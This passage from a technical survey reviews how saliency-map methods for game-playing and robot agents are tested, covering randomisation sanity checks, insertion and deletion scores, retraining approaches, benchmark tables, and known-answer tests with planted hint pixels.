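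This effect was strongest for digits on an empty background, and many Atari screens also show objects on a mostly empty background. If the reference image is black, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero whatever the weights, so only the brighter objects can have nonzero scores. The map of an untrained agent would therefore still appear to pick out objects.

LRP has a similar tendency. In ReLU networks without bias terms, one common version is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows that LRP maps of a photograph kept the structure of a bird after several blocks of a classifier were randomized, while maps from a modified version lost much of it. This result comes from a classifier, but it is relevant here because Beylier and colleagues chose LRP as their main method for agents.

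### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain mathematically why guided backpropagation behaves this way. They start with a network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer, all with random weights. Consider one small patch y of the image. In simplified notation, its contribution to the guided backpropagation map is

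g(y) = Σᵢ vᵢ⁺ wᵢ · 1[wᵢ·y > 0]

Here wᵢ is the i-th filter and vᵢ is the weight that connects its response at this position to the output. The bracket is 1 if the filter responds to the patch and 0 otherwise. The plus sign means guided backpropagation keeps vᵢ only if it is positive.

A random filter can point in any direction, but the filters that respond to the patch all point at least slightly towards it. When they are added together, their differences tend to cancel and the part they share, the patch itself, remains. If the weights are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation c, each filter contributes on average

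(c²/2π) · y/‖y‖

which is a scaled copy of the patch. The ordinary gradient uses vᵢ instead of vᵢ⁺. Its positive and negative values cancel too, so the average is zero and the map is noise. Adding up all the patches, Nie and colleagues prove that guided backpropagation approximately recovers the input image if there are enough filters, whichever output it is supposed to explain.

The averaging works with fewer filters when each filter is small. About a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1 if each covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours. In the paper's experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters recovered the picture better than a fully connected one with 70,000 hidden units. The agent's architecture may therefore affect how clearly guided backpropagation would redraw a game screen.

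Training changes the map because trained convolutional filters stop responding to some kinds of patch, such as those without edges, and these disappear from the map. This is not the change a user would hope for. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16, a well-known classifier, up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, more of the background vanished. Once those layers were loaded, also loading the final, fully connected layers made almost no difference.

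This qualifies the finding that guided backpropagation doesn't change at all. The map can depend on which patterns the early layers let through and still contain almost no information about how the later layers use them to make a decision. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed markedly, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

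### The test on Atari agents

Huber and colleagues applied the test to agents in their benchmark, which supplied several of the definitions above. They trained one DQN each for Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Breakout and Frostbite, a game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. They chose these games because DQNs play Breakout and Space Invaders very well but Pac-Man and Frostbite badly. The benchmark covers five perturbation methods: occlusion, the blur method, RISE, LIME and SARFA. As far as they knew, nobody had run the randomisation test on a range of perturbation methods before, even for classifiers.

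These methods have settings, such as the size of the patch that hides part of the screen. People usually adjust them until the maps look reasonable. Huber and colleagues instead tried 4,918 combinations on ten varied positions, scored them with an insertion test, and kept the best-scoring settings that took three seconds or less per map. For occlusion, these were black patches two pixels wide. They didn't tune for the randomisation test because they regard it as a way to find methods that don't work at all, not to measure how well a method works.

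Each agent has five layers. Huber and colleagues randomised the two fully connected layers first, starting with the output, and then the three convolutional layers. They compared the maps for 1,000 states of each game by rank correlation, SSIM and HOG correlation. Because a random network can reverse all the signs in a map without altering its pattern, they also compared each new map after multiplying it by −1 and kept the higher similarity. As a baseline, they compared 100 pairs of random maps, and the average similarity was below 0.04 on every measure.

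Occlusion, RISE and SARFA passed, with results comparable to those of the best gradient methods on classifiers. The blur method did worse. When only the output layer was randomized, its maps stayed much more similar to the originals than occlusion's did. Huber and colleagues consider this a serious fault because the output layer most directly influences the agent's decision.

Painting the circles black instead of blurring them made hardly any difference, but scoring only the change in the chosen action's Q-value, as occlusion does, made the maps depend far more on the learned weights. So the problem lay in the scoring formula, which adds up the changes in all the outputs, rather than in the blur.

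The algebra suggests why. The last layer of a DQN computes the Q-values as q = Wh + b, where h is the activity of the last hidden layer. If hiding part of the screen changes h by Δh, the blur method's score is ½‖WΔh‖². Now replace W with independent random weights of mean zero and variance c². With n actions, the average score is

½nc²‖Δh‖²

The score still tends to be high wherever hiding something causes a large change, Δh, in the hidden layer, which has kept its learned weights. But a map of the chosen action alone depends on w·Δh, where w is that action's row of weights. Replacing w with a random row can turn a large positive score into a negative one or one near zero.

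Unlike the chosen-action formula, the squared formula also can't produce negative scores, so some of the improvement may come from restoring the signs rather than from focusing on one action. Multiplying a whole map by −1 doesn't correct for this, because the signs may change in only some places. Squaring the chosen action's change as well would have separated the two effects.

Even so, the result supports Puri and colleagues' objection that the blur method mixes in actions the agent didn't take. The objection matters less to someone who only wants to know which parts of the screen affect the network at all, since the hidden layer may be a good place to look.

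LIME passed the test on rank correlation and SSIM, but its HOG correlation stayed very high. Huber and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of the superpixels. LIME divides the frame into the same superpixels for the trained and the random agent, so their borders stay in place even if the scores change completely, and HOGs pick up borders.

### Does guided backpropagation work better for agents?

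Rosynski and colleagues doubt that the criticism of guided backpropagation applies to agents, but they never ran the randomisation test. Their best evidence is a map of the DQN variant's advantage stream in Seaquest. This agent had learned to stay within a band of water and shoot left or right at whatever appeared there. The map showed stronger gradients around the fish at the agent's level than around the other two fish on the screen, which had hardly any. An ordinary edge detector would have outlined all three. But the weights of a random network also differ from place to place, so one fish could stand out by chance. If the same fish still stood out after the fully connected layers were randomised, the map would not be evidence of the agent's strategy.

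Rosynski and colleagues found a stronger contrast between positive and negative gradients in their better-trained agents. This also fits Nie and colleagues' account, because guided backpropagation depends on the convolutional layers, which change during training. Rosynski and colleagues compare the pattern around objects to a Laplacian filter, a standard edge detector, but argue that the network has learned to detect whole features instead of edges.

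The missing experiment would have taken little extra work, since the trained agents already existed. Huber and colleagues mention that in a 2021 study they ran the randomisation test on one relevance-propagation method for agents, but that result doesn't show whether guided backpropagation would pass. The classifier results and the theory give good reason to expect the same problem in agents, and Rosynski and colleagues' maps don't rule it out.

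### Can a good method fail, or a useless one pass?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result of this test depends on the task. An ordinary picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network should rely on it, and a random network may respond to it too, because nothing else in the image varies. The two maps would then look alike, and the method would fail the test even though both maps were correct.

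To separate the effect of the method from that of the task, they designed tasks for which a trained and a random network should have different maps. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a classifier to name only the object from a particular group, here the espresso. Maps of a random network highlighted both photographs. For the trained network, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. Guided backpropagation also passed a test with digits, in which the network had to tell whole digits from ones with the bottom half missing.

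These examples show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, at least when the network learns from its task to ignore part of the image, but they don't show that the method can explain why an agent chose left over right when both choices depend on the same objects. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the test, but they worry that once the tasks are chosen carefully, both methods pass and the test no longer helps to choose between them.

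Atari frames contain only a few bright objects, so if an untrained agent produces a similar map, that map might be partly correct. A fairer test would include scenes with prominent objects that the trained agent has learned to ignore.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, criticise the way the test measures similarity. For matching windows of two maps, SSIM contains the product

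(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)/(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁) × (2σ₁₂ + C₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the windows' average scores, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, σ₁₂ their covariance, and C₁ and C₂ small constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and the second factor almost vanishes. Noise therefore gets an excellent result.

A program that ignored the agent and produced fresh random noise each time would pass this test easily. In Huber and colleagues' calibration, pairs of random maps had similarities close to zero, the best possible result. For the same reason, the test favours plain gradients, which are noisy in deep networks, over smoother methods.

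Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of empty water, the layers above can't respond to it, and the patch should score zero both before and after the randomisation. They randomised the upper part of VGG-16 and found that LRP maps still marked a golf ball and its hole but not the grass.

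Strong signals also tend to stay influential when they pass into random weights. Suppose two groups of units of equal size feed into the next layer, and every unit in the first group is at least ten times as active as any in the second. Binder and colleagues prove that if the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group's has no more than about a 3% chance of being at least as large. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore often remain salient.

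To see whether their mathematical objections to the randomisation test matter in practice, Binder and colleagues compared it with an occlusion test on three image classifiers. For the occlusion test, they replaced the highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better on this test than plain gradients and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than both in the randomisation test. The researchers acknowledge that the occlusion test is imperfect because it feeds the network unnatural images. Several of them had helped to develop LRP, but the mathematical objections don't depend on that.

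They advise using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map, and not to rank the methods that pass. On that advice, the Atari results are no reason to prefer SARFA to RISE. The blur method's high similarity also looks less damning, because only a single layer was randomised and some similarity is legitimate in that case. But the version that scored only the chosen action used the same agents and the same blur, so the difference between the two versions must come from the scoring formula.

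### Attempts to repair the test

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström and colleagues, 2023) proposes two changes to the original test. "Smooth" randomisation uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the result. "Efficient" randomisation randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of comparing maps for similarity, on the idea that an explanation of a random network should be less orderly than one of a trained network. This also removes the choice of layer order, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) lists among the known flaws of the original test.

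Hedström and colleagues report that both versions are more reliable than the original. The efficient version should also detect the program that prints random noise, since the program's maps would be as complex before randomisation as after. But a rise in complexity is only indirect evidence that the map depends on the weights.

Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) avoid similarity measures in another way. They randomised image classifiers from the output down and checked whether the maps' insertion and deletion scores dropped. This avoids the problems of comparing maps, but makes the test subject to any problems with those scores.

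### What a pass is worth

The original test remains in use, and researchers sometimes conclude too much from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports low similarity between maps made before and after randomising an image classifier's weights, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result supports only the weaker claim that the highlighted regions depend on the weights.

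If someone took a perfectly faithful saliency method for Pac-Man and flipped every map left to right, the flipped maps would change as much as the originals when the weights were randomized. Their rank correlations would be identical, so the flipped method would also pass the test. But when the agent was avoiding a ghost on the left, the maps would highlight the corridor on the right. Passing is therefore at most a necessary condition for faithfulness. Because of the objections about tasks and lower layers, even a high similarity score between maps from the trained and randomized agents is a reason to investigate a method before rejecting it.

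## Do the highlighted pixels drive the agent's output?

The flipped Pac-Man maps pass the randomisation test because it doesn't check whether the highlighted pixels affect the agent. A more direct check is to cover or uncover those pixels and run the agent again. The insertion test uncovers the map's top-ranked pixels on a blank frame, which should quickly restore the agent's original output if the map is right. The deletion test covers them on the real frame, which should quickly change that output. The flipped maps would do badly because they would uncover the wrong corridor first.

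### From a ranking to a score

In an insertion test, the experimenter starts with a frame that contains no information, such as an all-black one, and reveals the real pixels in the order the map ranks them. After each step, the experimenter records the agent's output on the partly revealed frame. The map's score is the area under the curve of output against the share of pixels revealed. A large area means the output recovered early.

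Suppose a frame has four patches that contribute 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to an agent's output, which is 0 when all of them are hidden and 1 when all are visible. A map that ranks the patches in this order produces the outputs 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Each step takes up a quarter of the horizontal axis, and its area is that quarter times the average of the outputs at its two ends:

¼ × (0.3 + 0.7 + 0.85 + 0.95) = 0.70

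A map that ranks the patches in the reverse order produces 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1:

¼ × (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.3 + 0.7) = 0.30

Random orders average 0.5.

A deletion test starts with the full frame and covers the top-ranked patches first, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The better map produces 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, with an area of 0.30. Deletion gives no more information than insertion here, because each patch contributes a fixed amount to the output. The two tests can disagree when one patch can replace another. Suppose a Pac-Man agent goes left if it sees either of two ghosts on the right. Revealing one ghost restores the full output, but covering one changes nothing until the other is covered too. Maps that find pixels sufficient for the output therefore do better on insertion, and maps that find pixels necessary for it do better on deletion.

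### What changes for an agent

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber and colleagues used only insertion, because they thought deletion was too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps. They revealed 84 pixels per step, about 1.2% of the frame, and recorded the agent's output for the action it had chosen on the full frame. Within each of LIME's superpixels, they revealed the pixels in random order.

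For each map, Huber and colleagues drew a Q-value curve to judge how well the map explains the agent's estimate of its situation, and an advantage curve to judge how well it explains the choice of action. Q-values differ greatly between states, so they divided each one by the Q-value of the uncovered frame, which makes every curve end at 1. They also tried rescaling the curves to start at 0, but the scores then varied far more from state to state, and a curve turned upside down whenever the agent valued the fully covered frame above the uncovered one. They did not scale the advantage, so the areas under the advantage curves are not comparable between games.

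The blank frame was either black or filled with random noise. Most Atari games have a near-black background, so starting from black is roughly like removing every object from the screen. The test covered 1,000 states per game and included random maps as a baseline.

### Results on four games

The table gives the average areas for the black start, taken from the study's preprint. For LIME, it gives the result for the best of three ways of dividing the frame into superpixels.

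| Game and output | Random map | Occlusion | Blur method | SARFA | RISE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, Q-value | 0.53 | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | 0.06 | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 0.51 | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
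| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 2.13 | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 7.48 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Occlusion did best on the Q-value in Pac-Man and Frostbite and came close to the best in Space Invaders. SARFA did best on the advantage in the same three games. These results fit what the two formulas measure.

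In Breakout, LIME did best on both outputs. One of its three versions came first or second on every Breakout measure in the main comparison, including those with the noise start. The reason is unclear, though superpixels may help by revealing a whole ball or stretch of bricks at once. Scores also varied most in Breakout, where LIME's 7.48 has a standard deviation of 9.6 between states.

Most of these advantages disappeared with the noise start. Huber and colleagues already suspected from their tuning that the colour of the perturbation was responsible, so they added a version of occlusion with grey patches instead of black ones and a version of SARFA that blurs instead of painting black.

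| Game and output | Random map | Occlusion, black | Occlusion, grey | Blur method | SARFA, black | SARFA, blur | RISE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, Q-value | 0.85 | 0.54 | 2.98 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | −0.22 | −0.52 | 0.44 | −0.03 | −0.74 | 1.12 | −0.01 | −0.36 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 0.88 | 0.56 | 3.54 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
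| Frostbite, advantage | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | −1.10 | −0.70 | 0.07 | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.75 | −0.39 | −0.81 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.89 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Breakout, Q-value | −2.21 | −0.72 | −0.83 | −1.01 | −3.19 | −0.80 | −0.97 | −0.48 |
| Breakout, advantage | −0.76 | −0.42 | 0.40 | −1.52 | −0.92 | −0.40 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

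Negative areas arise because some agents gave the covered frame strongly negative values.

Random maps beat every method in the main comparison when measured by the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders, though that comparison did not include the grey and blurred versions. They led by only 0.02 in both games. Scores vary so much between states that, even with 1,000 of them, the averages are uncertain by about 0.04 in Frostbite and 0.13 in Space Invaders. The random maps' lead is therefore too small to show that they are better, but no method in the main comparison did reliably better than chance on this measure.

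The grey and blurred versions beat the random maps there, clearly in Frostbite and narrowly in Space Invaders, but they lost this lead on the black start. Grey occlusion scored 0.32 on the Q-value in Pac-Man, compared with 3.08 for black occlusion and 0.53 for random maps. Blurred SARFA scored 0.23 on the advantage, down from 1.70. No method was best on every test. RISE came closest to working on all of them, but it usually scored far below whichever version of occlusion or SARFA suited the test.

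### Does the test favour methods that resemble it?

Occlusion with black patches measures how the agent's output changes when part of the frame turns black, and an insertion test that starts from a black frame measures almost the same thing in reverse. Grey patches probably suit a test that starts from noise because the noise averages to mid-grey. If so, a method scores well for using the same perturbation as the test, not for being faithful. The test would also be unfair to gradient methods, which use no patches, although integrated gradients with a black reference image would use black to represent missing information, as the black start does.

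Huber and colleagues accept the dependence but interpret it differently. They argue that no method shows which region mattered most in general, and that each measures something narrower. In Pac-Man, painting an object black removes it from the maze, so black SARFA shows which objects' presence affected the choice of action, and black occlusion shows which affected the agent's estimate of its situation. Someone who wants to know how the presence of objects affects the agent has good reason to use black in both the method and the test.

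This reply is fair for a game with a black background and a clear question. It doesn't help someone who has no reason to prefer black to noise, because the winning method then depends on an arbitrary choice. It also doesn't make the test independent evidence. When the method and the test use the same perturbation, a high score mostly confirms that effects measured one patch at a time still hold when many patches change together. They could fail to hold, as in the example of the two ghosts, where covering either one alone has no effect, so occlusion would score both at zero.

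Perturbing the frame, as the tests do, also doesn't guarantee that a method will score well. The blur method does this, but it scored only slightly above random maps on most of the black-start measures. Its squared formula may partly explain the low scores, because it ignores whether a change is positive or negative, whereas an insertion test on the Q-value favours maps that rank the pixels that raise the Q-value first and those that lower it last.

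### What can the output on a half-covered frame show?

During training, an agent never sees a frame in which 30% of the pixels are real and the rest are black or noise. Its network still produces Q-values for such a frame, but those values may be a poor guide to how the agent handles unaltered frames.

The areas in the black-start table suggest that this is a real problem. Random maps score close to 0.5 on the Q-value in three games, which is what we would expect if the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1 and the output recovers steadily. Every curve ends at 1, so on that axis occlusion's area of 5.65 in Frostbite would mean that the partly revealed frames had, on average, more than five times the Q-value of the real frame. A few states with very small original Q-values could account for much of this, because Huber and colleagues divide by that value. Another possible reason is that occlusion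 ranks dangers last, since hiding them raises the Q-value. The agent would then see the rewards but not the threats for much of the test. Either way, the map with the highest area here is the one that most inflates the agent's Q-value, which may not be the one that best explains the Q-value of the real frame.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how misleading altered images can be with image classifiers. They replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, so the original network must have failed largely because the images were unfamiliar.

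In RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), the experimenter uses one saliency method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top 10% with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and records its accuracy. The experimenter then repeats this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A better method makes accuracy fall faster. By this measure, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients were no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map, but two variants did far better than random, one that squares the noisy gradient maps before averaging and one that takes their variance.

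This procedure requires 1,350 training runs for 18 ways of ranking pixels, three datasets, five levels of removal and five repeats. A later study of classifiers, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), ran ROAR only on a dataset of small images because of the computation required.

For an agent, the test would take much more computation. A classifier's training images are fixed, so the experimenter can make all the maps in advance, but an agent's frames depend on its actions, so every step of the new agent's training would need a new map from the original agent. For the master's thesis *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Helmboldt (2022) trained agents to play Breakout for up to 30 million steps. At three seconds per map, the limit that Huber and colleagues set for perturbation methods, the maps for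 a 30-million-step run would take nearly three years on a single machine. Helmboldt's gradient maps took less than 1/24 of a second each, which would reduce this to about two weeks at most. Testing five levels of removal with five repeats each would require 25 runs for each saliency method.

Even with unlimited computing power, retraining would test a different agent from the one the map explains. An agent that learns Breakout without seeing the ball may find another strategy and reach positions that the original agent never reached. It might also learn to use the covering itself, for example by following a grey patch that always hides the ball.

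Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the one they set out to explain, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network as well. They support retraining with an artificial dataset of 16 inputs, only four of which carry information about the answer. Without retraining, removing the 12 uninformative inputs quickly destroys a simple linear model's accuracy, so the worst possible ranking, which puts those inputs first, looks good. With retraining, accuracy holds until informative inputs are removed.

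But the formula behind their data allows another interpretation. All the inputs share a noise signal, so a model can use an uninformative input to cancel the noise in an informative one, much as someone might subtract a recording of background hum from a recording of speech. If the model does this, the test without retraining correctly shows that it used those inputs, and ROAR shows that another model could manage without them. The first result is the relevant one for explaining a particular agent.

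Another approach avoids retraining the network by making the altered images more natural. ROAD (Remove and Debias) replaces the removed pixels with values estimated from their neighbours, so that the gaps blend into their surroundings. In an Atari game, filling in the ball's pixels this way would leave an ordinary-looking stretch of background. The agent's input could still be one that never occurs in play, for example if the ball vanished from only one of the four frames the agent receives.

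Both remedies may also be biased. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD scores favour blurry maps. The 2021 study of small images found a similar effect with ROAR, where smoothing one method's maps raised that method's score to the level of the two best methods. A likely reason is that a model can roughly infer a single missing pixel from its neighbours, but removing a block of pixels removes those neighbours too. On Atari screens, where the ball covers only a few pixels, a test that favours blurry maps could favour the wrong methods.

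A precaution that takes less work is to concentrate on small changes to the frame. A deletion test starts with the real frame, which is still nearly intact after the first few steps, whereas an insertion test starts with its least natural frame. Huber and colleagues had a good reason to avoid deletion, but that choice left their results more exposed to the problem of unfamiliar frames.

### A benchmark with different winners

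*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared saliency methods on agents for six games. In four games, the agent receives a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. In the other two, Breakout and Pong, it receives images. For these two, the benchmark covers the blur method, SARFA, integrated gradients and two methods based on Shapley values, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP. A Shapley value is an input's average contribution over all combinations of the other inputs. DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values in a backward pass through the network, and GradientSHAP combines them with integrated gradients.

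The benchmark includes four tests of faithfulness. Two of them set pixels to zero and measure how often the agent still chooses the same action. This should happen rarely when the top-ranked pixels are removed and often when the bottom-ranked ones are. The other two add a little random noise to the top-ranked or bottom-ranked pixels and measure how much the output for the chosen action changes. A little noise keeps the frame closer to real ones than black patches do.

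| Test | Better if | DeepSHAP | GradientSHAP | Integrated gradients | SARFA | Blur method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, top pixels to zero | low | 0.162 | 0.260 | 0.292 | 0.253 | 0.258 |
| Breakout, bottom pixels to zero | high | 0.630 | 0.655 | 0.652 | 0.270 | 0.387 |
| Breakout, noise on top pixels | high | 1.748 | 1.755 | 1.812 | 1.225 | 1.370 |
| Breakout, noise on bottom pixels | low | 0.347 | 0.384 | 0.364 | 0.991 | 0.621 |
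| Pong, top pixels to zero | low | 0.111 | 0.114 | 0.128 | 0.147 | 0.148 |
| Pong, bottom pixels to zero | high | 0.160 | 0.153 | 0.169 | 0.148 | 0.150 |
| Pong, noise on top pixels | high | 2.271 | 2.453 | 2.213 | 2.375 | 2.346 |
| Pong, noise on bottom pixels | low | 0.699 | 1.164 | 0.770 | 1.500 | 1.077 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods, in which they include the two SHAP methods, are significantly more faithful than perturbation methods. Three of the four Breakout tests support this. In the fourth, SARFA and the blur method beat both GradientSHAP and integrated gradients. In Pong, SARFA and the blur method beat DeepSHAP and integrated gradients when the noise was on the top-ranked pixels.

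The Pong results with pixels set to zero show very little, because almost any masking seems to have disrupted the agent. Even when the researchers removed the pixels that a map ranked lowest, the agent kept its action only about 15% to 17% of the time, roughly as often as if it had chosen at random among Pong's six actions.

The benchmark also scored each method twice, ranking pixels once by signed score and once by absolute score, and kept the better result. SARFA and the blur method produce only positive scores in this benchmark, so their two rankings were identical and they could not benefit from the choice. Another reason these methods did poorly, according to Xiong and colleagues, is that both consider the effect on all actions, while the noise tests measure only the effect on the chosen one.

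These results suggest that perturbation tests don't always favour perturbation methods. They don't contradict SARFA's success in the earlier study, which came from measuring the advantage. The benchmark has no test that separates the advantage from the state value, so a method can't score higher for explaining only the choice of action.

### From single outputs to whole games

The comparisons so far all score the agent's output on one frame at a time. A large change in a Q-value may leave the action unchanged, and a changed action may not reduce the reward, but a single wrong move can lose the game. To measure how much the highlighted pixels affect the reward, the experimenter has to remove them at every step as the agent keeps playing.

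Helmboldt tested this in Breakout with seven saliency methods and two agents, a weak one that scored 38 points and a strong one that scored 380. At each step, the program made a saliency map from the unaltered screen, painted the top-ranked pixels black and let the agent choose its action from the altered frames. The share of pixels painted black rose from 0 to 10%. The table shows the share needed to cut the reward to 5% of its original level. For the strong agent, that level is about the best that random play achieves.

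| Method | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Plain gradient | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| LIME, Quickshift superpixels | not reached | 1.4% |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb superpixels | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Grad-CAM | not reached | 2.7% |
| SmoothGrad | not reached | not reached |

LRP's lead with the strong agent is fairly convincing, because the reward stayed near zero at every higher level of deletion. The order of the other methods is much less certain. Helmboldt played only one game for each method and level, and the results varied so much that the weak agent sometimes doubled its score with pixels deleted. With RISE, the strong agent's reward fell to the threshold at 1.4% deletion, but then rose again and stayed below the threshold only from 4.6%.

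The thesis also reports no results for random maps or for a program that only finds the ball. LRP did best because deleting the pixels it highlighted removed the ball, which any player needs to see in Breakout. A ball detector that used no information about the agent would probably have done just as well.

SmoothGrad failed because it mostly marked empty background, and painting black pixels black changes nothing. For the same reason, any test that removes pixels by painting them in the background colour can't detect when an agent relies on a space being empty.

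RISE and LIME mostly deleted patches or rows of bricks and left the ball and paddle visible. A person could easily have kept playing, but the strong agent's score collapsed. Helmboldt concludes that the agents use the bricks as points of reference. They may, but a hole of an unfamiliar shape in the wall could also have disrupted the network. Deleting an equally large patch of other bricks would help distinguish these explanations.

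*See like a Robot* (2026) reports a control of this kind for a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. This model also receives the 3D position of each point in the image. Hiding the positions of the robot and the target object lowered its success on eight pick-and-place tasks. The robot still succeeded 51.5% of the time when the same mask covered an irrelevant part of the scene, and 52.5% of the time when an equal number of scattered pixels were hidden. The drop therefore depended on what was hidden, not just on how much.

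*VLA-Trace* (2026) similarly hides objects, the gripper or the robot's body and measures how often several robot models complete their tasks. It notes that a patch of flat colour can leave an object's outline visible, so covering an object doesn't always remove it. Both studies can show that a region affects the robot's behaviour, but they don't compare saliency methods, because they chose the regions by what they contained rather than by a saliency map's ranking.

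Kim and Park (2026) did use rankings in *IMPACT-VLA*, but of whole inputs instead of pixels. Their robot model receives images from two cameras, readings of its own position and a written instruction. They divided each of 30 simulated tasks into three to six phases and ranked every combination of input and phase, such as the wrist camera during the first phase. One ranking used the immediate change in the robot's action after replacing an input, which is close to what a perturbation map measures. Their own ranking used the change in the final success rate, estimated by rerunning the task many times with different inputs replaced.

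Kim and Park then replaced the top one to five combinations with average values and measured how far the robot's success rate fell. On this deletion test, where a higher score is better, their ranking scored 0.81, the ranking by immediate change 0.67 and a random ranking 0.28. The immediate effect on an action is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to what the robot needs. Part of the gap between the first two scores was to be expected, because Kim and Park built their ranking from the same replacements and success rate that they used to test it. No ranking scored above 0.10 on the insertion test, because the robot could rarely complete a task with only a few of its inputs intact.

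Their experiments also show why the two kinds of measurement can disagree. A later input sometimes made up for the loss of an earlier one. In about 62% of the pairs of inputs that seemed to carry overlapping information, the later input helped to save the task without bringing the robot's arm back towards its original path. A test of single outputs would have counted the changed movements as a large effect, even though the robot could still complete the task.

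## Does the map find a cause that was planted in advance?

When covering part of a frame changes an agent's output, the agent may have relied on the covered pixels, or it may be reacting to an unfamiliar picture. In a known-answer test, the experimenter avoids this ambiguity by building a model that has to rely on a particular part of its input, then checking whether each saliency method highlights that part.

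The model must use the planted feature, which the experimenter can check by changing the feature and seeing whether the output changes. Penalising a map for highlighting anything else is fair only if the model ignores it, which is much harder to arrange.

### Hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues ran a test of this kind on game-playing agents. They encoded the most probable action of a strong "expert" agent in a few pixels at the top of every frame, with one position for each action, and trained new agents to predict the expert's policy from these frames. They called these agents "overfit" because the agents could copy the expert from these hint pixels alone. They trained control agents in the same way but gave the hint pixels random values, so these agents had to learn from the game itself.

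The researchers stopped training after three million frames, when every agent's average score was at or above the human baseline. They could not tell the overfit agents from the controls by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly between the two groups in all three games.

The control agents make this result much more convincing than maps of the overfit agents alone would be. Both groups had hint pixels on their screens, so an edge detector would have marked those pixels for both. The maps could differ consistently between the groups only if they depended on what the agents had learned.

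But Greydanus and colleagues tested only their own blur method and judged the maps by eye. Plain gradients or Grad-CAM might have done just as well, and the methods can't be ranked without a score. The researchers also don't report changing the hints to see whether the overfit agents followed them. In some frames, these agents' maps highlighted the ball as well as the hint pixels. The agents may have used both, or the method may have been wrong about the ball. Showing the agents a hint for "left" when the expert would go right would help settle this. If they went left almost every time, the ball could have had little effect on their choice.

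### Turning the experiment into a score

The simplest score is the share of a map's total saliency that falls on the hint pixels. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, use this measure for image classifiers:

Attr(H) = Σ_{i in H} |sᵢ| / Σᵢ |sᵢ|

Here sᵢ is the score of pixel i, H is the planted region, and the sum in the denominator covers the whole image. If the hints take up 2% of the frame, a map of random scores will have about 2% of its saliency there, and a perfect map of an agent that uses only the hints will have 100%.

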